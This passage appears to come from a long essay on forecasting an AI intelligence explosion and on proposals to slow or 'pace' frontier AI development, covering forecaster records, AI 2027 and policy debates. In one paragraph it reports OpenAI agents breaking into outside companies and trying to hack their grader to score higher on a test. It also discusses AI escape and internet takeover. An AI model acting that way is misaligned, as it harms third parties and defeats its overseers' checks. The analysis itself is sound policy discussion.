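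The paper's other argument, which does not depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. People can also estimate how long a large amount of routine work will take, but they are bad at predicting when someone will have an insight. For example, Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of the Riemann hypothesis hinted that mathematicians were probably not about to solve it, but Claude and Alpöge solved it fourteen years later.

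The habit of predicting human-level AI in "twenty years" shows that many dates had little evidence behind them, but not that the technology will always be twenty years away. If it arrives around 2030, everyone who gave the usual figure in about 2010 will have been right, though they will deserve little credit for repeating it.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Over the past few years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Many came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

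| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath tests | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
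| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about the two test scores than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster was further off. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

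The mathematics forecast is the most striking failure, because the researchers answered in December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

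An older tournament gave similar results. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters debate and revise their predictions over four months in 2022. The institute later checked the questions that had come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI won gold, which was also the subject of the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

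Todd traces many of his errors to two causes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low test scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when under steady progress they tend to double at regular intervals.

Because of the first cause, these misses are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated one trend would mispredict mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the six misses may amount to little more than one error. If progress slowed, the same forecasters could look too optimistic just as quickly.

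Other reviews rate forecasters more favourably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with actual scores at the end of 2025. The respondents predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the 352 researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, had on the whole got the pace "just right" on 32 milestones. Yet according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

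Todd's "almost everyone" is too sweeping, but the errors do tend in one direction. He and most of the panel correctly expected little effect on the wider economy by now, with no large change in GDP or employment. Todd's worst overestimate was of revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their intelligence explosion in 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though they did not think an explosion more likely than not by then. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived would reach 50 per cent only at the end of 2029.

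Several newspapers missed this distinction in January 2026 and reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the end of the world. They had compared his old most likely year with his new median, the date by which he gives AGI a 50 per cent chance. The medians had also moved, but by less. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 nine months later. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at publication, and then to 2035.

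In 2026 both men reversed direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By November all the team's forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

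The team has also graded the scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

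The scenario's predictions had mixed results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, while the forecast was 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of that year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the leading company. China was predicted to have merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but it had not. American companies had also not reached the level of security the scenario described.

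An overall figure doesn't show these differences, and it depends on which measures the authors chose and how they combined them. In February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, while averaging by category gave about 65 per cent. The speedup AI gave to AI research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, was then only about 17 per cent of what the scenario implied.

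In November the same measure appeared to be ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach for another five months. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

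A swing that large probably reflects poor measurement as much as sudden progress. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The team was right to change its forecast in response to strong evidence, but the new dates depend heavily on a single, very uncertain estimate. Some forecasters outside the team had already revised their forecasts in the same direction, based on other evidence. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 to just under 30 per cent.

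### What AI researchers think of an explosion

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but AI Impacts has also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed them on the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Each time, about half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, and fewer than a third thought it likely.

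Those answers barely changed in seven years, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from about 2060 to 2047. Many researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT that capable AI was closer, but not that it would lead to runaway progress.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven people mentioned a shortage of computing power and five a shortage of data.

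Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was recognising good ideas, since a machine can easily produce many ideas. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts.

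Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and some said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. Sceptics also noted that companies need to impress investors and tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress.

The sample cannot show how common any of these opinions is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably raised the number who were worried. The interviews took place before AI solved famous mathematical problems and before METR's study of Anthropic, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

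### How much a track record proves

Kokotajlo has predicted AI's abilities more accurately than most superforecasters, which is a good reason to take his next forecast of abilities seriously but a weaker reason to believe in a runaway. Two forecasters could both have expected AI to score over 90 per cent on FrontierMath by now and still disagree about r. One might think r is 1.3 and expect a runaway once AI takes over the research, while the other thinks it is 0.7 and expects none. Because both predicted the score, it isn't evidence for either view of r.

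A missed date is similarly weak evidence against the mechanism. Good's argument was about what would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and it went untested because nobody built one in the twentieth century. The miss does count against how he chose dates, and the failures of 2001 and of many other forecasters are good reasons to put wide margins on any new date. Only a failure that came after the conditions for an intelligence explosion had been met would count against the explosion itself, for instance if a company automated all of its AI research and progress did not speed up.

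The sceptics' errors also count against only some of their views. A person who thought in 2024 that AI was thirty years from solving a great mathematical problem should now be less confident about what machines cannot do. But progress in mathematics does not test Narayanan's claim that new abilities spread slowly through the economy, and the figures for output and employment still fit that claim. They also fit Kokotajlo's view, since he expects most of the economic change to come after AI has automated its own research.

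## Whether people can bring about, steer or stop a Singularity

Kokotajlo and his colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow progress. Many earlier forecasters saw no need to state this assumption because they thought nobody could slow progress. Others worked to bring the Singularity about, and still others wanted governments to forbid it. Several of the most prominent people in this debate have changed sides.

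### A future that nobody chooses

Vinge gave the best-known argument that people cannot avoid the Singularity. In his 1993 paper he wrote that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from his law of accelerating returns. Vinge still thought that people could influence how the Singularity began, and he compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off.

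Vinge's argument assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence first benefits, as the first to build a cheaper factory or a faster missile does. But if the first superintelligence escaped its builders' control, they would gain nothing from being first, and a government that expected this would have no reason to race to build one.

"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a movement that treats technological progress as inevitable and urges people to promote it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as "Beff Jezos", started it in 2022 with a few other pseudonymous writers. They argued that thermodynamics favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that people should stop resisting it. The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider audience in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He argued that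 slowing AI causes the deaths of people whom AI would have saved.

Andreessen's point is serious, and anyone who proposes a delay has to count those lives. The argument from thermodynamics is much weaker. The second law rules out a fall in the total entropy of an isolated system, and a civilisation can obey it whether or not it builds superintelligence. Also, if nothing could stop the acceleration, it would not need a movement to defend it against regulators.

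### Working for the Singularity

Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky later asked him for the word and gave it a narrower meaning. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) lists activism among its principles, so a Singularitarian in this sense works to bring the Singularity about and does not merely expect it.

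Yudkowsky tried to define the term exactly in an earlier draft, but gave up because he thought its meaning would change once the event began. He expected that if the event happened in public and took longer than milliseconds, everyone who took it seriously would try to affect it, and the result would be "a madhouse".

At first Yudkowsky mainly wanted to make the Singularity happen sooner. "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, held that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves. About 150,000 people died every day, and a superintelligence might be able to save them. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence.

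### Joy's case for refusal

In April of the same year, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had alarmed him. He worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might produce machines or microbes able to copy themselves and spread, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He also feared that a small group could cause a catastrophe with these technologies, because they would require little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons take rare materials and large facilities to build.

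He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research altogether. His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States renounced them on its own in 1969, and an international treaty followed in 1972.

Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government, deprive sick people of cures, and drive the research underground, where less responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower bans, such as one on tiny machines able to reproduce in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected instead that Joy had extrapolated the technology without accounting for society. Nuclear power and genetically modified food had both looked unstoppable until the public turned against them.

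Brown and Duguid meant this as a reason to be less frightened than Joy, but it is also evidence against Vinge, because people have slowed profitable technologies that their rivals could have adopted. Joy's own precedent, the renunciation of biological weapons, has a mixed record. Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the 1972 treaty, which provided for no inspections.

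AI has so far been easier to monitor than the technologies Joy feared. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres too large to hide easily. Monitoring gets harder as algorithms improve. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer can get the same result two years later with a ninth of the chips, so any legal limit on chips would have to keep falling to remain effective.

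### Yudkowsky's reversal

Within eight months of founding his institute, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that great intelligence would bring benevolence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated whether an AI would help or harm people as an open question. He still intended to build a "Friendly" AI, and the paper described the design he thought it would need.

Yudkowsky gradually concluded that making such an AI safe was much harder than making it powerful, and that other people would make a powerful one first. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president, gives the full argument. It argues that companies train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, so it may acquire aims that match its makers' wishes during training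 but not afterwards. A superintelligence with such aims would use up resources that people need to live, and nobody would get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop further progress, with monitors watching every large collection of chips.

In 1996, Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion and wanted to hasten it. He still expected one in 2025, but he had changed his mind about what it would do to people, so he now wanted to stop it.

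The book's argument doesn't fully support its title. The possibility that training will produce the wrong goals is a good reason to expect danger, but it doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain. But a reader who puts the chance of disaster at only one in ten could still support the treaty, since few people would board an aircraft that had a one in ten chance of crashing.

### From pausing to pacing

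In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The institute's polling found that 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

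A pause that lasts until certain conditions are met is more sensible than a fixed six-month pause, because the conditions define what the pause must achieve. But somebody would have to decide whether scientists agreed, and regulators would have to identify a project as an attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded.

The heads of AI companies were still arguing that nobody could slow down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described what was coming as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because powerful AI is simple to build and authoritarian countries would keep going.

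By June Anthropic thought the world should at least have the option of slowing AI development. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, told CNN that AI was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They disagreed with one another about many other issues.

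The subject became more urgent after an accident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

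OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI wrote during that pause, says developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any leading run of reinforcement learning.

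These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without being ruined, but not that it would stop for a year or before anything had gone wrong.

Amodei publicly changed his position on 12 September. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

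He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thought that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower.

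Governments asked for less than the companies had offered. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the pact only "a start". The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling in a statement for the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

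### What the proposals would limit

People who now agree on slowing AI down disagree about what to limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. On the same day, 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman added that the limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week later he also called for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and said that we were on the eve of the singularity. In June 2025, he had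 said that we were past the event horizon.

In September, Chan and colleagues recommended a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow, a means of shutting down dangerous research experiments, and tools for checking that other countries keep their agreements. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow (Transformer, "The strongest AI bills yet", December 2026). Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that companies should stop all AI research while governments negotiate.

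| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a much better model to improve later models | 60 to 90 days for each model, at first |
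| Altman and Brockman | How far AI's ability exceeds people's | No fixed period; the limit could rise |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | The growth rate of capabilities, if the government chooses | Open |
| Lifland | All AI research and development | Until an international agreement on a slowdown, or until talks fail |

Timing is a problem for the draft law because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, by which time Kokotajlo's team expects AI to have already taken over the research.

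### How much time a speed limit buys

A waiting period lengthens the generation time, the interval between one AI system and the next that Ord thought so important. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the doublings of software quality shrink from 4.5 months towards zero, and the first nine take about 17 months. If a waiting rule made every doubling last at least three months, the first two would take as long as before, the other seven would take 21 months, and all nine would take 29. Software would then improve sixteenfold a year, which is still extremely fast, but the formula would never reach infinity.

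So the rule has little effect at first and a large effect later. Lifland's more detailed model gives similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every small improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

His assumption that the rule covers every improvement is generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into ten small ones.

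Anthropic has begun with much smaller steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland calculates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low.

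Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. If he is right, a delay of a few months would be useful practice but far too short.

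Smith argues that pacing would fail against a true intelligence explosion of the kind in Vinge's novels, where AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes some threshold. If there were such a threshold, a single violation would be enough to set one off. If ten companies could cross it, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any year despite the rules, the chance that none of them did so in five years would be about 8 per cent.

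This is a good argument against relying on a slowdown forever, but a weaker one against a slowdown that gives researchers time to learn how to make the machine safe before somebody crosses the threshold. In most current models, acceleration takes months rather than no time at all, and it depends on large data centres that an inspector could visit. Pacing would help most if progress is fast but not instantaneous. If progress is slow, as Smith thinks possible, governments can respond in the ordinary way.

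### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics of the July statement suspected the companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among several objections it finds reasonable, including that the statement is naive about China and that the companies could stop without asking Washington. Critics had also questioned Anthropic's motives in June, when the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

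Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Even if they are, sincere people can still write rules that favour their employers. The effect depends on the rule. A waiting period for the most capable models mostly holds back the leader, since a rival three months behind could draw level during a 90-day wait. Costly audits that apply to everyone mostly hold back small firms. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the developers' "commercial advantage", which is more or less what critics accuse him of wanting to protect. Coordinated pacing also faces a legal difficulty, because competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and Amodei accepts that some of his plan would need government support.

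He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China and its controls on chip exports while asking China to cooperate. China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it in second place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a pause as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Lifland would have American companies stop first to convince China that the offer is serious. If China raced anyway, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing.

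Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 8 and winning the race alone at 10. If racing is safe, it will race even when its rival slows down. But if it thinks racing brings a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, winning alone is worth only 7 on average. It would then prefer to slow down, provided its rival did too and it could check. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make such checks possible, but they can do so only in countries that admit them.

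### Inevitability as an excuse

Talk of inevitability is convenient for the people who build AI, because nobody can be blamed for what nobody could have prevented. Landymore compares Altman's worries about the speed of AI to a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and adds, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is partly unfair, because one company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to another. Competition excuses much less than people claim, though. It may explain why OpenAI trains large models, but not why the company chose to make the technology that could start an intelligence explosion one of its main goals. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

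Amodei has since rejected the fatalistic view. In his November essay he criticises people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how companies and governments behave. In January he called the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", but he still believed that nobody could slow AI down. That belief is self-fulfilling too, because if every company and government expects the others to race, none will put much effort into an agreement, and they will all race.

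### Whether belief helps to produce a Singularity

Believers in a Singularity have helped create the companies that might bring it about. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and he became one of their first backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. People who left OpenAI, partly out of concern for safety, founded Anthropic. Each group added another competitor while fearing what would happen if somebody less careful built AGI first.

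A forecast can also become a target. For decades chip-makers planned their research around Moore's law because they expected to lose customers if they fell behind the predicted doubling. Forecasts of when AI research will be automated may now work in a similar way, with investors using them to decide how much to spend and competing companies using them to decide how fast to move.

But belief doesn't make the research problems any easier. In the standard equation, progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.8 and excited investors triple the effort, progress becomes about 2.4 times as fast. If r is below 1, however, no amount of enthusiasm will make that burst a self-sustaining explosion. Belief can bring forward the day when AI does all the research, but what happens afterwards depends on r, which is a property of algorithms and chips.

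Believing that an intelligence explosion is possible can also delay it, by giving people a reason to stop. Chalmers thought that people choosing to stop was the most likely obstacle to an explosion. Most of the people who signed the July statement work for the companies that are furthest ahead, and they want to slow down because they think an explosion may be close.
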